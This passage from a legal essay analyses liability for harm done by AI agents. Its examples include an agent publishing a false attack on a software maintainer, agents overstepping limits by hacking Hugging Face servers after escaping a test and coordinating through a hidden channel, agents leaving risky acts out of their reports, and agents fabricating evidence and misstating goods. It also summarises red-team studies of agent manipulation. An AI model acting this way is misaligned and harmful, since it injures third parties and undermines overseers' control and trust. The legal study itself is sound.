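The duty also extends beyond one post. An operator who knows that an agent has attacked someone has been warned that it could happen again, much like the owner of a dog that has already bitten. Pausing the scheduled tasks would have taken almost no effort, while leaving the agent running exposed other maintainers to the same kind of attack. A careful operator would have stopped the agent, read what it had published, removed the false parts and preserved the logs.

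The agent's account later defended its operator in a GitHub comment, arguing that a boss can retrain or dismiss a subordinate, whereas an operator can do little more than add a note to an agent's instructions. That is wrong, because an operator can switch an agent off. Shambaugh eventually asked for that, and the account then stopped posting. The comment also suggested that a boss who objects only afterwards bears less responsibility than one who urged restraint beforehand, which is close to the opposite of how negligence works.

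Accounts differ on whether the post stayed online. Particle News' *Matplotlib Maintainers Rebuff AI Agent, Lock Discussion After Bot's Public Attack* reported that it was taken down, though a copy remained in the public change history. Shambaugh wrote that it had stayed up after the apology. Both could be true if the removal came later, but a court would need to know the dates.

The news site Ars Technica shows how differently a known publisher can respond to its own mistake. Its article about the attack included quotations attributed to Shambaugh that an AI tool had made up. Within days the site withdrew the article and admitted the error, and the reporter apologised under his own name. Shambaugh still wanted a fuller explanation, but he and the site's readers knew whom to ask.

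### Whom Shambaugh could have sued

The operator was the obvious defendant. American courts let a claimant sue an unknown person as "John Doe" and then demand records that might reveal the person's name. Many courts protect anonymous speech by following *Dendrite International v. Doe* (New Jersey, 2001), which requires the claimant to try to notify the speaker and produce evidence for the claim before the court orders disclosure. Shambaugh could have asked for GitHub's records of the account, but these might have revealed only an email address and some internet addresses. He found clues to the operator's location and background himself, but chose not to publish them because he did not want a witch hunt.

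A lawsuit against GitHub would have been unlikely to succeed. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a 1996 federal statute, generally prevents claimants from treating an online service as the publisher of what someone else posts, even after a complaint. The statute also protects users of online services, but the operator probably could not use that protection by arguing that the words came from the agent. It applies to information provided by another "person or entity", and an AI agent is probably neither.

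Anyone suing a model's developer would first have to establish which model wrote the post, which would be difficult because the operator used several providers. The developer could also rely on *Walters v. OpenAI* (2025), in which a Georgia court rejected a radio host's claim after ChatGPT falsely told a journalist that the host had been accused of embezzlement. The journalist had not believed it, and OpenAI had warned users about errors. The agent's post differs because it was public and persuaded some readers, but the court also found no evidence that OpenAI had been careless.

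### What platform terms give a victim

Under GitHub's terms of service effective from 27 April 2026, only a human may create an account. That person may set up a "machine account" for automated tasks, but remains "ultimately responsible" for what it does, even if several people direct it. Users are also responsible for any harm their content causes.

These terms do little to identify the person responsible. GitHub requires a valid email address, but the owner of a free account doesn't have to give a real name. The minimum age is 13, so the owner may be a teenager with no money.

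Moltbook tightened its terms after Meta bought it in March 2026. Under the earlier rules, agents were responsible for what they posted and people had to monitor them, according to AI News' *Meta Updates Moltbook Terms to Make Users Liable for AI Agent Actions*. The new terms make users "solely responsible" for their agents' actions and omissions. Digital Today reported the change, citing a Business Insider article of 16 March. The new terms came too late to affect the Rathbun case, and the attack did not take place on Moltbook.

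The privity rule generally prevents a victim from suing on an operator's promise to a platform. California law governs GitHub's terms, and under the California Supreme Court's decision in *Goonewardene v. ADP* (2019), an outsider can enforce a contract only if benefiting that outsider was a motivating purpose of the contract and a lawsuit would fit the parties' aims. GitHub's terms weigh against meeting that test. In a nonbinding summary of the clause on disputes, GitHub warns users that if they harm someone else, "we will not be involved."

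GitHub's terms can even leave a victim worse off. Shambaugh used GitHub too, so he had agreed to release the company from all claims connected with his disputes with other users. The operator had agreed to cover GitHub's costs if someone sued the company over the operator's use of the site. Both clauses protect GitHub and provide no money for the person the agent harmed.

A victim can still use the terms as evidence. An operator who agreed to be responsible for a machine account will find it hard to persuade a court that nobody was supposed to supervise it. The terms also let GitHub remove content or suspend an account at any time, with or without a reason. For many victims, getting GitHub to do so would be worth more than a lawsuit, but GitHub has no duty to them to act on a complaint.

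### Projects that require a human

Software projects have made their own rules about agents. Matplotlib asked for "authentic engagement" in an earlier version of its *Contributing guide* and warned against posting AI output as comments. It now bars bots and agents from interacting with the project directly, whether by submitting code, reporting problems or commenting. It may ban people who harm the project through irresponsible use of AI, or report them to GitHub.

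Other projects have similar rules but require human involvement at different stages. NumPy's *AI Policy* requires a person to check and submit AI-written code and to disclose which tools they used. Numba's *AI Tool Use Policy* bans agents that act in the project's spaces without human approval. webpack's *AI Usage Policy* lets contributors use any tool if they read the output before asking anyone else to review it, and holds them fully accountable for the result.

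These rules give maintainers a quick reason to reject an agent's work, which saves volunteers' time. Operators can also read in advance what a project expects, so an operator whose agent ignores the rules will have trouble claiming to have taken reasonable care. The rules do not create a right to damages, and a ban has little effect on someone who can open another account.

Project rules would not have prevented the attack on Shambaugh. Matplotlib already required a human in the loop, and the agent attacked him because he applied that requirement. It published its post about him on its own website, where the project's rules did not apply and only the operator could have insisted on reading it first.

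## Agents that harm other agents and their owners

The Rathbun agent attacked a person directly, whereas the shop owner's buying agent hurt the rival seller only through the rival's own agent, which kept processing offers until it had spent $5,000. An AI agent has no legal personality, so it cannot be a victim in law. The operator who owns the harmed agent has to sue and show a loss.

### Six agents and twenty researchers

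*Agents of Chaos* describes an experiment that Shapira and colleagues ran early in 2026. They set up six OpenClaw agents on isolated virtual machines. The agents had lasting memory, email and access to a Discord server, and they could run commands on their machines and rewrite their own instructions. For two weeks, twenty AI researchers tried to make the agents misbehave. The paper presents eleven cases in which the agents failed and five in which they mostly resisted.

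A researcher asked two agents, Ash and Flux, to keep answering each other's messages. They did so for at least nine days and used about 60,000 tokens, the units of text by which AI companies charge. During that time they designed a protocol for coordinating agents, and Flux set up a background task to check for new messages indefinitely. At an assumed price of $10 per million tokens, the exchange cost about 60 cents. The same person seems to have owned both agents, so neither ran up a stranger's bill.

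Unsafe practices spread between agents too. Ash adopted a set of rules that an outsider had planted and could still change. It then removed people from the chat server and emailed another agent, Flux, to try to make it shut down. Without being asked, Ash also sent the rules to a third agent, Jarvis, and explained what they were for.

After the two weeks ended, a researcher posing as Ash's owner gave it a made-up story about a dangerous man and told it to warn everyone. Ash emailed the accusation to its entire contact list, and within minutes several recipients were asking about it. Ash would also have posted the story on Moltbook if the site had not suspended its account.

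Contact between agents also did some good. An agent called Doug noticed that a researcher had made the same suspicious request to him and to another agent, Mira. Doug warned Mira, who had already complied but said she would refuse such requests in future.

Shapira and colleagues wanted to show that these failures can happen, which takes only one clear case, and they did not estimate how often. The study therefore helps a claimant who has to prove that a type of harm was foreseeable, but a court cannot use it to decide whether a $2 check on each task would have been worth the money. It is also weak evidence about agents that nobody provokes, because people started most of what the agents did and the agents' scheduled tasks often failed to run.

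### Larger networks

Microsoft Research's *Red-teaming a network of agents* (2026) describes a test of an internal platform with more than 100 agents. The agents acted for many different people, which is closer to a real marketplace. In one test group, a single malicious message reached all six agents, and each disclosed its owner's private data and passed the message on. The message circulated for more than twelve minutes and set off over 100 calls to AI models, which the agents' owners were liable to pay for.

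In another test, a false claim that one agent was behaving suspiciously drew 299 comments from 42 agents, some of which invented evidence to support it. The agent that first posted the claim wrote 108 of the comments, although its owner had neither written nor approved the post. A small fraction of agents on the platform adopted security habits that slowed such attacks.

In *Agents in the Wild*, Zhang, Mei and colleagues (2026) observed 27,269 agents on Moltbook, a social network for agents, for nine days without intervening. They flagged 15,915 attacks, or about one in every thirty posts and comments. Agents complied in 4.9% of the replies to attack posts, and warned others or reported the post in 7.5%. But the researchers detected attacks by matching text patterns, so some of the flagged posts may only have discussed an attack.

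Manik and Wang (2026), in *OpenClaw Agents on Moltbook*, found that 18.4% of 39,026 posts contained language that could prompt an agent to act. This measure is very loose, because their list included words as common as "use" and "should". These posts drew more warnings from other agents than other posts did, but Manik and Wang could not tell whether any agent had carried out the instructions. *MoltNet* (2026), which followed 148,000 agents for a month, found that early hostile posts made later replies more hostile, but that agents rarely escalated a quarrel and tended to disengage. Moltbook provides good evidence that agents encounter a lot of bad advice, but only weak evidence that their owners lose money as a result.

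### Harm that nobody intended

An agent can also bother strangers even when no one is attacking it. In *Agent Meltdowns*, Jha, Triedman and colleagues (2026) gave agents ordinary tasks and simulated everyday errors, such as a missing web page or a file the agent had no permission to open. In 1,297 of 2,000 runs with an error (65%), the agent did something the researchers rated as medium or high risk. They found only one such act in 406 successful runs without an error.

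Many of these acts endangered the agent's own user, but some involved outsiders. Agents running on GPT-5 planned, attempted or made unwanted contact with third parties 192 times. One agent was supposed to fetch a dataset from a website that limited its requests. It found the site owner's CV, took an email address from it, wrote to ask for the data and went on searching the owner's GitHub account. The email tool was simulated, so no message reached a real person.

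The shop owner's flood of offers could start the same way. Errors made the agents take two to three times as many steps as usual, and a buying agent that encounters a fault on the marketplace may keep trying. The shop owner might never hear about it, since the agents left about half of the risky acts out of their final reports. Operators therefore can't supervise an agent very well just by reading its reports.

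### Bills and damaged memory

A computing bill is the most obvious loss and one of the hardest to recover, because *Intel v. Hamidi* requires harm to the computer or its use, and negligence law seldom compensates purely financial loss. In the Microsoft Research work, the circulating message used up the victims' budgets for running tools, which may have kept their agents from doing other work. An owner who can prove that an agent was out of action for several hours has lost the use of it, which might satisfy *Hamidi*. The rival should therefore record how long its agent was unavailable to real buyers, as well as what the offers cost.

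The old tort of trespass to chattels fits corrupted memory better. In another of Microsoft's tests, an agent added an attacker's text to its own standing instructions. If such a change makes the agent unreliable, its owner can point to altered files on a particular computer and the cost of restoring them. The defendant would reply that the agent changed its own files after reading a message it was free to ignore. That defense is weak if the sender meant the agent to make the change, since permission to send someone a message doesn't include permission to reprogram their software. It is stronger if one agent innocently passed on bad advice, because trespass to chattels requires intentional interference.

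### Leaked data

Zhang and colleagues found 572 strings on Moltbook that looked like API keys, the passwords programs use to access paid services. Anyone who copies a working key can spend the owner's money, a loss the owner can calculate.

Private information is harder to value. The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, lets people claim compensation for distress as well as financial loss. The EU's Court of Justice held in 2023 that they must prove some damage, though it need not be serious. American federal courts are stricter. In *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021), the Supreme Court refused damages to people whose credit files contained a false terrorism alert, because no outside business had seen those files.

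The owner of an agent that leaks information may also face claims from other people. In *Agents of Chaos*, an agent named Ash gave a stranger a list of 124 emails, most of which had nothing to do with that person. The senders had trusted Ash's owner with those emails. They might sue the stranger for obtaining the list, but the owner would be much easier to identify, and they could argue that the owner should never have given such an agent access to the mailbox.

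### Bad bargains

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) let AI agents trade real possessions for 69 of the company's employees. The agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total. In parallel test runs, Anthropic secretly gave some people a weaker model, Claude Haiku 4.5, and others the stronger Claude Opus 4.5. An Opus agent sold a broken folding bike for $65, while a Haiku agent got $38 for the same bike from the same buyer. Opus sellers got an average of $24.18 from Haiku buyers and $18.63 from Opus buyers. People rated the deals as equally fair whichever model represented them, so those who did worse apparently saw no reason to complain.

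*The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (2026) cites other early studies in which the less capable agent predictably lost. *When Agents Shop for You* (2026) describes research in which negotiating agents overspent.

The law does little for owners who get a poor deal. They have a contract with the other side, and courts enforce it unless there was deception, unfair pressure or something close to it. That seems right for the bike, because an owner who wants better prices can pay for a better agent, and a court that reopened every deal between unequal agents would have to decide what each item was worth.

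K99.1FM's *What happens to your money if your AI trading agent makes a mistake* (2026), a syndicated article, describes a trading bot that sent $250,000 instead of a small tip. An owner may be able to recover a mistaken payment from the recipient, even if the owner was careless, but has to find the recipient first.

Deception is a better ground for a claim, and simulations suggest that it could be common. In *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets*, Lei, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) built a market in which seller agents knew the quality of their goods and buyer agents did not. When only ratings restrained the sellers, they exploited the system and misstated quality. They did so less when they could back a statement about quality with a deposit, which a buyer could win by showing that the statement was false.

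An example with invented prices shows why deposits work. Goods advertised as high quality sell for $10, and cost $6 to make if they are good and $2 if they are not. An honest seller therefore earns $4 per sale and a dishonest one earns $8. If sellers lose a $7 deposit when a buyer successfully challenges their claim, a dishonest seller who is successfully challenged on every sale earns $1 per sale. Honest sellers then earn more on average as long as buyers successfully challenge more than four in seven false claims.

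*LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries* (2026) looked at sellers who know better than the customer what the customer needs, as a car mechanic does. Human sellers cheat some of the time, but AI sellers cheated almost always or hardly ever, depending on their objective. Fraud was high among agents told to pursue their own interest and among agents with no stated objective. An operator therefore could not easily escape blame by pointing out that nobody told the agent to lie.

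A misled buyer can usually cancel a contract over an important false statement, even if the seller believed it. This rule works well for AI agents because the buyer does not have to attribute knowledge to software. Damages for fraud normally require proof of knowledge or recklessness, and the best evidence of either may be the objective the operator chose for the agent.

### Lost reputation

A false statement about an agent is defamatory only if readers connect it with a person or company and think worse of them. After Ash wiped its own email set-up and wrote about it on Moltbook, an agent from outside the laboratory put Ash on a list of "arrests" for stealing credentials. Few readers would have known who owned Ash, so its owner would have had a weak claim. A business that trades under its agent's name would have a stronger one.

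If buyers avoid a seller's agent because of a false statement about its reliability, the seller may be able to sue for trade libel (malicious falsehood in English law). The seller generally has to prove that the speaker knew the statement was false or did not care whether it was true, and often has to prove lost sales as well. On Microsoft's platform, 42 agents repeated or discussed a lie that none of their owners had told. Only the attacker had the required state of mind, and the posts contained nothing to identify that person.

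### Was the injured owner careless?

If a human clerk at the rival's business had answered thousands of pointless offers, an American court would normally count the clerk's carelessness against the rival's claim. An AI agent cannot be careless in law, so the shop owner has to show that the rival was careless. The rule that makes it hard to hold operators vicariously liable for their agents also protects injured owners from responsibility for their own agents. If courts start judging agents by the objective standard that Ayres and Balkin propose, they should apply it to the injured owner's agent as well as the operator's.

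The shop owner might argue that it was careless to run an agent that obeys strangers. The agents in *Agents of Chaos* did most of what strangers asked unless it looked openly harmful, and an owner who has read about such cases has been warned. But an agent that ignored strangers would be useless on a marketplace. An ordinary owner also cannot fix the weakness, which Shapira and colleagues argue is built into these systems because a language model receives its owner's instructions and a stranger's message as the same kind of text and cannot reliably tell them apart.

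Buying a better model helps only up to a point. In *Magentic Marketplace* (2025), a simulated market where agents chose restaurants and contractors for customers, one small model kept buying without comparing sellers. Microsoft found small models easy to manipulate, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 was nearly immune. But GPT-5 struggled when Microsoft moved its tests from a simple market to a network of agents.

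It makes more sense to judge owners by what they let a misled agent spend, disclose or change. The rival could have capped its agent's spending for 20 cents per task, and a court could fairly reduce its damages for not doing so. An owner who set a sensible cap should not have its damages reduced just because a stranger misled the agent. The opposite extreme is an owner who gives an agent access to a full mailbox, permission to run any command and a company credit card, and then lets anyone talk to it.

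A claimant's own fault matters most in a negligence claim. Most American states reduce the damages in proportion to that fault and reject the claim if the claimant bears half or more of the blame (the exact line varies). A few reject it for any fault. Courts have traditionally made no reduction for intentional wrongs, so if the rival could prove that the shop owner meant to run up the bill, the rival's own failure to set a cap would probably not matter.

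Courts generally refuse damages for losses that the victim could easily have avoided, so timing can matter more than each side's percentage of fault. If the flood lasted ten hours and cost the rival $500 an hour, but the rival ignored an alert after the second hour, it might recover only the first $1,000.

When two agents keep each other busy, both owners can lose money. Suppose that sending the offers cost the shop owner $1,000, and a court put 80% of the blame on the shop owner and 20% on the rival. The rival's claim would be worth $4,000. In most states the shop owner would have no counterclaim, because the shop owner was mostly to blame. A few states, including California, reduce a careless claimant's damages but never reject the claim for that reason. There the counterclaim would be worth $200, and the shop owner would pay the rival $3,800.

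### When an outsider manipulated the first agent

Suppose a stranger tricked the buying agent into flooding the rival. The stranger is the main wrongdoer and would owe the rival compensation, but may be impossible to find. The rival would sue the shop owner, who would answer that someone else deliberately caused the harm.

That answer succeeded in *Smith v Littlewoods* (1987), a Scottish case decided by the House of Lords. Youths broke into an empty cinema owned by Littlewoods and started a fire that damaged neighbouring buildings. Littlewoods did not have to pay, largely because it had no reason to expect a fire. Nobody had told it that youths had been getting in and had already tried to light fires. American courts are often more willing to hold a careless person liable when the conduct was careless precisely because it created a risk of the stranger's wrongdoing.

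The rival would have a stronger case if it showed that the shop owner had ignored an earlier incident, a complaint from the marketplace or a published flaw in the software. By late 2026, a business that runs agents can hardly deny knowing that agents can be manipulated, but general knowledge of that kind, in that case about vandals, did not make Littlewoods liable.

The shop owner may still be responsible for the flood even though a stranger played a part in it. A limit of 20 offers an hour would have stopped the flood whether it came from an attacker, a vague instruction or a fault on the marketplace. If the shop owner should have set that limit anyway, the rival does not need to prove that this particular attack was foreseeable.

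A court might put 60% of the blame on the stranger, 25% on the shop owner and 15% on the rival. If nobody finds the stranger, the result depends on who bears the stranger's 60%.

| Rule | The shop owner pays | The rival bears |
|---|---|---|
| The shop owner took reasonable care and owes nothing | $0 | $5,000 |
| Each careless party answers only for its own share | $1,250 | $3,750 |
| The shop owner also answers for the stranger's share | $4,250 | $750 |

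The American Law Institute recommends that defendants who failed to protect someone from the specific risk of an intentional wrong be liable for the wrongdoer's share of the damages as well as their own, though states differ. Otherwise a shop owner whose job included guarding against wicked strangers would pay less the more wicked the stranger was. The rule is hard on a hobbyist running an agent, who could owe nearly the whole cost of someone else's crime. Still, the hobbyist chose to put the agent on the marketplace, and the rival it harmed had no say in how it was set up.

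The false accusation that Ash sent out would have raised the same problem if its target had been real. The target could have sued the impostor for defamation. Ash's owner was also a victim of the impostor, but had connected a large contact list to an agent that could not reliably check who was giving it orders. An American court that treated the target as a private person would probably have asked whether the owner was careless to do so.

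The case looks different if the stranger instead manipulated the rival's agent into inviting the offers. The shop owner's agent would then have done what the rival's agent asked, and the rival would have little reason to complain. The marketplace's records could look almost identical in both cases. The messages that would show which agent was manipulated are in the two agents' own logs, and a shop owner who blames a stranger should have to produce them.

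## The Hugging Face break-in and the first lawsuits, July to November 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, while OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack. No outsider had manipulated the agents. In a technical report that August, OpenAI wrote that they had been trying to solve their test questions and that nobody had intended the attack. OpenAI was both developer and operator, since it had built the models and set them running.

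The test contained 898 exercises and ran in a closed environment, with some of the usual safeguards against hacking switched off. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), 198 of the exercises had never been solved by any of the company's models, and these made up 93% of the exercises that the agents discussed with one another. Agents that got stuck looked for answers outside the environment and guessed that Hugging Face might have them. Most already had the right answer but wrongly assumed that the grader would not accept it, so the break-in did not raise their scores.

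The agents ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, copied four private code repositories and obtained credentials for its live systems. *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again* (Constantin, 2026) reports the first lawsuit's allegation that about 1,200 agents exchanged messages through a hidden channel and about 700 of them joined the attack.

### Warnings before the attack

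OpenAI's two accounts give this sequence:

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team saw an agent using the message channel and saw agents reaching the internet without permission |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raised an alert, and on-call staff advised that the test did not have to stop |
| 5 July | Staff found that agents had taken control of an internal service, and shut it down |
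| 7 July | OpenAI resumed its hacking tests |
| 8 July | Agents got back onto the internet |
| 11–13 July | Agents broke into Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face publicly disclosed an intrusion |
| 19 July | An alert led OpenAI to investigate |
| 20 July | OpenAI connected its agents to the intrusion and told Hugging Face |
| 21 July | OpenAI disclosed its role publicly |

Hugging Face stopped the intrusion itself, as KQED reported. By OpenAI's dates, the company told Hugging Face the source of the attack nine days after the first break-in.

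OpenAI concedes in hindsight that it could have responded faster to some early signals. It says the leaders handling the July outage did not know about the message channel or understand its significance. OpenAI had repaired the flaws it knew about before restarting the tests, but the agents then found a different one.

The restart would still be the strongest evidence in a negligence claim. Repairing one flaw was a weak precaution against agents that had just shown they would look for others. OpenAI also reports that the guardrails in its public products would have recognised the attack as unsafe. A company may have good reason to switch off the filters that make a model refuse to hack, because it can't measure what the model can do with them on. That reason doesn't apply to monitoring, which can raise an alarm without changing the test result.

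### Hugging Face's demands

Clément Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, asked OpenAI for the agents' execution traces, the step-by-step records of their actions, so that researchers could study them. He also asked for $100 million of computing power to help the Hugging Face community build cyber defences. OpenAI had agreed to neither request when The Next Web published *Hugging Face is billing OpenAI $100mn for hacking it* in late July.

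On 26 August OpenAI published its findings with short extracts from the agents' reasoning. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) came out the same day. METR is a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and two of its staff wrote the report with a contractor for Redwood Research. The two reports partly met the first demand, but extracts chosen by the company that ran the agents are a poor substitute for the full record.

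Hugging Face has not sued. It would have a much easier claim than most victims of AI agents, because California's computer-crime statute lets a computer's owner sue for losses caused by a violation. The owner has three years to sue from the date of the act or the discovery of the damage. Hugging Face could recover only the losses it proved, though, and the $100 million was not an estimate of its losses.

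Hugging Face's costs probably included a good deal of staff time. Investigators had to go through more than 17,000 actions by the agents. Commercial AI tools blocked their requests for help because the tools could not distinguish a victim examining an attack from an attacker, so Hugging Face used a Chinese open-weight model instead. Quick access to OpenAI's records might have saved some of that work, and a lawsuit would have given Hugging Face a way to demand those records.

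### The nonprofit's lawsuit

On 29 September Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a nonprofit law group, sued OpenAI in a California state court. LASST's founder, Tyler Whitmer, said the group sued because the obvious plaintiff was doing nothing, according to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026). LASST is seeking court orders and legal fees, but not damages.

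LASST owns none of the computers the agents entered, so it could not sue directly under the computer-crime statute. It relied instead on California's Unfair Competition Law, which lets a plaintiff challenge a business practice because it breaks another law or because it is unfair. A private plaintiff must have lost money or property because of the practice. LASST says its staff diverted dozens of hours from other projects to brief regulators, civil society and the public about the attack.

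California's Supreme Court accepted a similar argument in *California Medical Association v. Aetna* (2023). The association had spent 200 to 250 staff hours responding to an insurer's policy that it believed harmed doctors and patients. The court held that diverted staff time can count towards standing if the organisation spends it defending an existing mission rather than on the lawsuit. LASST's claim is weaker because OpenAI can reply that such a group briefs people about dangerous technology anyway. LASST would probably lose on this point in federal court, because the US Supreme Court held in 2024 that an organisation cannot "spend its way into standing" by gathering information and campaigning.

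Lost staff time did not help Intel in its trespass claim against Hamidi. In this case it might be enough to get LASST into court, but it would not entitle the group to compensation.

The computer-crime claim depends on the word "knowingly". The statute forbids knowingly accessing a computer without permission, or causing someone or something else to access it. LASST alleges both that the agents knew what they were doing and that OpenAI's employees or officers caused the access "either with actual knowledge or in willful blindness" (Lotz, 2026, *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*).

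If software can have knowledge, there is plenty of evidence for the first allegation. One agent wrote that attacking Hugging Face was "arguably unauthorized" and carried on. METR found that agents described their own conduct as unethical and did not try to alert a human. But a court would need a new rule to treat what an agent wrote as its operator's knowledge. The 1996 decision that treated a telephone company's computers as its agent was only a small step toward such a rule.

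The second allegation follows settled law but has less evidence to support it. Staff knew by June that agents were misbehaving inside OpenAI's network, and one team had seen them reach the internet. But an agent that reads a public web page against OpenAI's wishes has not necessarily entered anyone's computer unlawfully. Wilful blindness usually requires a person to strongly suspect the truth and deliberately avoid confirming it, and by OpenAI's account, staff missed the significance of what they saw. A court might add together what different employees knew, as a federal appeals court allowed in a 1987 case against the Bank of New England, but even collectively they may not have known that agents were breaking into another company.

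LASST has a stronger argument that OpenAI "accessed" the computers than Amazon had that Perplexity did, because no customer was using OpenAI's agents. If the agents were tools, like Comet's assistant, OpenAI was using them, and Hugging Face had never agreed to let them into its private systems.

LASST also argues that OpenAI acts unfairly by leaving others to bear the consequences of its risky decisions. That claim does not require proof that anyone at OpenAI knew about the break-in, so it could survive even if the computer-crime claim fails.

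The main order LASST requests largely repeats the statute. It would forbid OpenAI from "knowingly accessing" other people's computers without authorisation, directly or through its agents. If OpenAI did not knowingly access Hugging Face's computers, a similar accident would not violate the order. An order to stop a test when agents leave their environment, and to investigate before restarting it, would be easier to enforce and would better protect future victims.

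OpenAI told the press that the lawsuit was "completely without merit", without saying which part of the claim it would contest.

### What section 1714.46 rules out

LASST expected OpenAI to argue that the agents had acted by themselves, so it cited section 1714.46 of California's Civil Code. AB 316 created that section, which took effect on 1 January 2026. Under it, any defendant who "developed, modified, or used artificial intelligence" alleged to have harmed the plaintiff may not argue in its defence that the AI "autonomously caused the harm".

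The section does not create a new claim or make anyone strictly liable. It expressly lets defendants raise other defences, offer evidence on causation and foreseeability, and show that someone else was partly at fault. The plaintiff still has to prove every element of its claim.

| What an operator might argue | Does section 1714.46 rule it out? |
|---|---|
| The agent acted by itself, so I am not responsible | Yes |
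| I owed this person no duty of care | No |
| I chose, instructed and monitored the agent with reasonable care | No |
| Nobody could have foreseen this kind of harm | No |
| The loss would have happened anyway | No |
| The developer or the victim was partly at fault | No |
| I did not know, under a law that requires knowledge | Probably not |

The last line matters most to LASST. An operator who denies knowing about a break-in is disputing part of the plaintiff's case, not admitting the wrong and blaming the software. Both arguments may rely on the same facts, because an agent's acting without instructions is some evidence that its operator did not know. A court could reasonably consider that evidence when deciding what the operator knew and still refuse to treat autonomy as an excuse. LASST is right that section 1714.46 prevents OpenAI from blaming its agents, but LASST will have to prove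 in some other way that OpenAI knew about the break-in.

The section also refers to harm "to the plaintiff". The agents harmed Hugging Face directly, but LASST's loss came from its own decision to respond, so OpenAI may argue that the section does not apply to this lawsuit.

In the marketplace example, the shop owner could not defeat a claim under Californian law by proving that the buying agent decided to flood the marketplace with offers. But that was always the least convincing defence, and the rival seller would still have to recover a purely financial loss, which is harder than overcoming that defence.

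### California's lawsuit

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November. In his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, he calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" and dismisses talk of rogue AI as science fiction. He alleges that OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment, missed or ignored signs that agents had escaped, and misled the public about its safeguards. According to the complaint, OpenAI admitted to his office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing.

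Bonta's version of the discovery conflicts with OpenAI's. He alleges that OpenAI, by its own account, learned of the problem from Hugging Face. OpenAI's report describes an internal alert on 19 July and a message to Hugging Face the next day. A court should settle the order of events, because that order determines whether OpenAI found the attack through its own monitoring. In either version, Hugging Face had announced the intrusion days before.

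Unlike LASST, the state can sue under the Unfair Competition Law without having lost anything, and it can seek penalties of up to $2,500 per violation. If a court counted one violation for each of 80 losses of control, the maximum would be $200,000. If it counted one for each of 700 agents, the maximum would be $1.75 million. Californian courts have sometimes counted every misleading communication separately, so the allegations about OpenAI's public promises could lead to much larger penalties than those about the break-in. Bonta also wants OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from them, according to *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026).

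His other claim is public nuisance, a substantial and unreasonable interference with a right the public shares. In the closest Californian precedent, *People v. ConAgra* (2017), an appeal court held three companies liable for promoting lead paint for use inside homes when they knew it was dangerous. The state did not have to show that the companies knew which houses contained it. By analogy, Bonta could rely on OpenAI's knowledge that its models were dangerous, without proving that anyone knew about Hugging Face. That knowledge is much easier to prove than the kind LASST needs.

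But a public nuisance must affect a considerable number of people. The paint was in a very large number of homes, while the July attack lasted about two and a half days and mainly hit one company. Bonta relies on the other incidents and on the risk to anything connected to the internet. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) reports Bonta's complaint that OpenAI has withheld details of those incidents, which makes that part of the case hard to assess. OpenAI maintains that most were of low severity and had little or no effect. If that is true, the 80 incidents strengthen the nuisance claim less than one might expect from their number.

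The argument about foreseeability is stronger. OpenAI had warned about AI-powered attacks for years, it was testing the ability to hack, and its agents had already taken over one of its own systems. It did not need to predict the victim or the method to foresee that the agents might break into someone else's system. If a court found in a final judgment that OpenAI could have foreseen this, Hugging Face could try to rely on that finding in a later claim for damages. Hugging Face would receive no money from the state's lawsuit itself.

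OpenAI responded publicly that the state had singled it out over a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified. That may be relevant to which safeguards were customary, but an industry's customary practice can still be careless. Bot Mutiny's *California Sues OpenAI Over Hugging Face Attack* (2026) found no report of a ruling or of a formal answer from OpenAI by 17 November.

### Finding out and telling the victim

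Anthropic's incidents support OpenAI's point that the problem is common. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, September 2026) describes four cases in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during hacking tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation, but someone had misconfigured the tests and connected them to the internet. Misconfiguring a test is an ordinary operator mistake, and courts can deal with it under negligence law without deciding anything about autonomy.

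A smaller case shows more about the duty to detect harm. In July, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip about unsolved murders to a Philadelphia police website. Anthropic disclosed it in October in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). The police had marked the tip as spam, so it seems to have done little damage, but Fortune reported that they called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable". A believable tip could have led detectives to investigate an innocent person during those two months.

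The false tip also appears in a lawsuit that four nonprofits filed in November against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) cites the tip alongside other incidents, including one in which Claude got past a paywall to reach Georgia's vote-count data.

American law has no general rule requiring an operator to tell third parties what its agent has done to them. California's data-breach statute requires the business that held the data to notify people whose personal information an intruder has taken. After an attack like this one, the victim might therefore have to notify its users, while the operator of the agents would not.

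General tort law comes closer. Under the American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, a person whose conduct creates a continuing risk of physical harm must take reasonable care to prevent or limit that harm, even if the original conduct was not wrongful. This could require an operator to warn someone whose machines its agent has damaged. It is much less certain that the duty covers stolen credentials or a computing bill, because physical harm means injury to people or tangible property.

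Road traffic law offers a better model. A driver in California who hits a parked car must find the owner or leave a note with a name and address, whoever was at fault. Otherwise the owner has no practical way to know whom to ask for payment. The victim of an AI agent is often in the same position, and may also need to know what the agent copied or changed and whether it is still running.

But a duty that begins only when the operator knows about the harm would have helped little in these cases. OpenAI says it told Hugging Face within about a day of its 19 July alert, but it had taken longer than that to notice the problem. Such a rule would also give operators a reason not to look for harm. The duty should begin when a reasonably careful operator would have discovered the harm. In the ten-hour marketplace flood, an alarm that stopped the shop owner's agent after one hour would have cut the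 rival's loss from $5,000 to $500.

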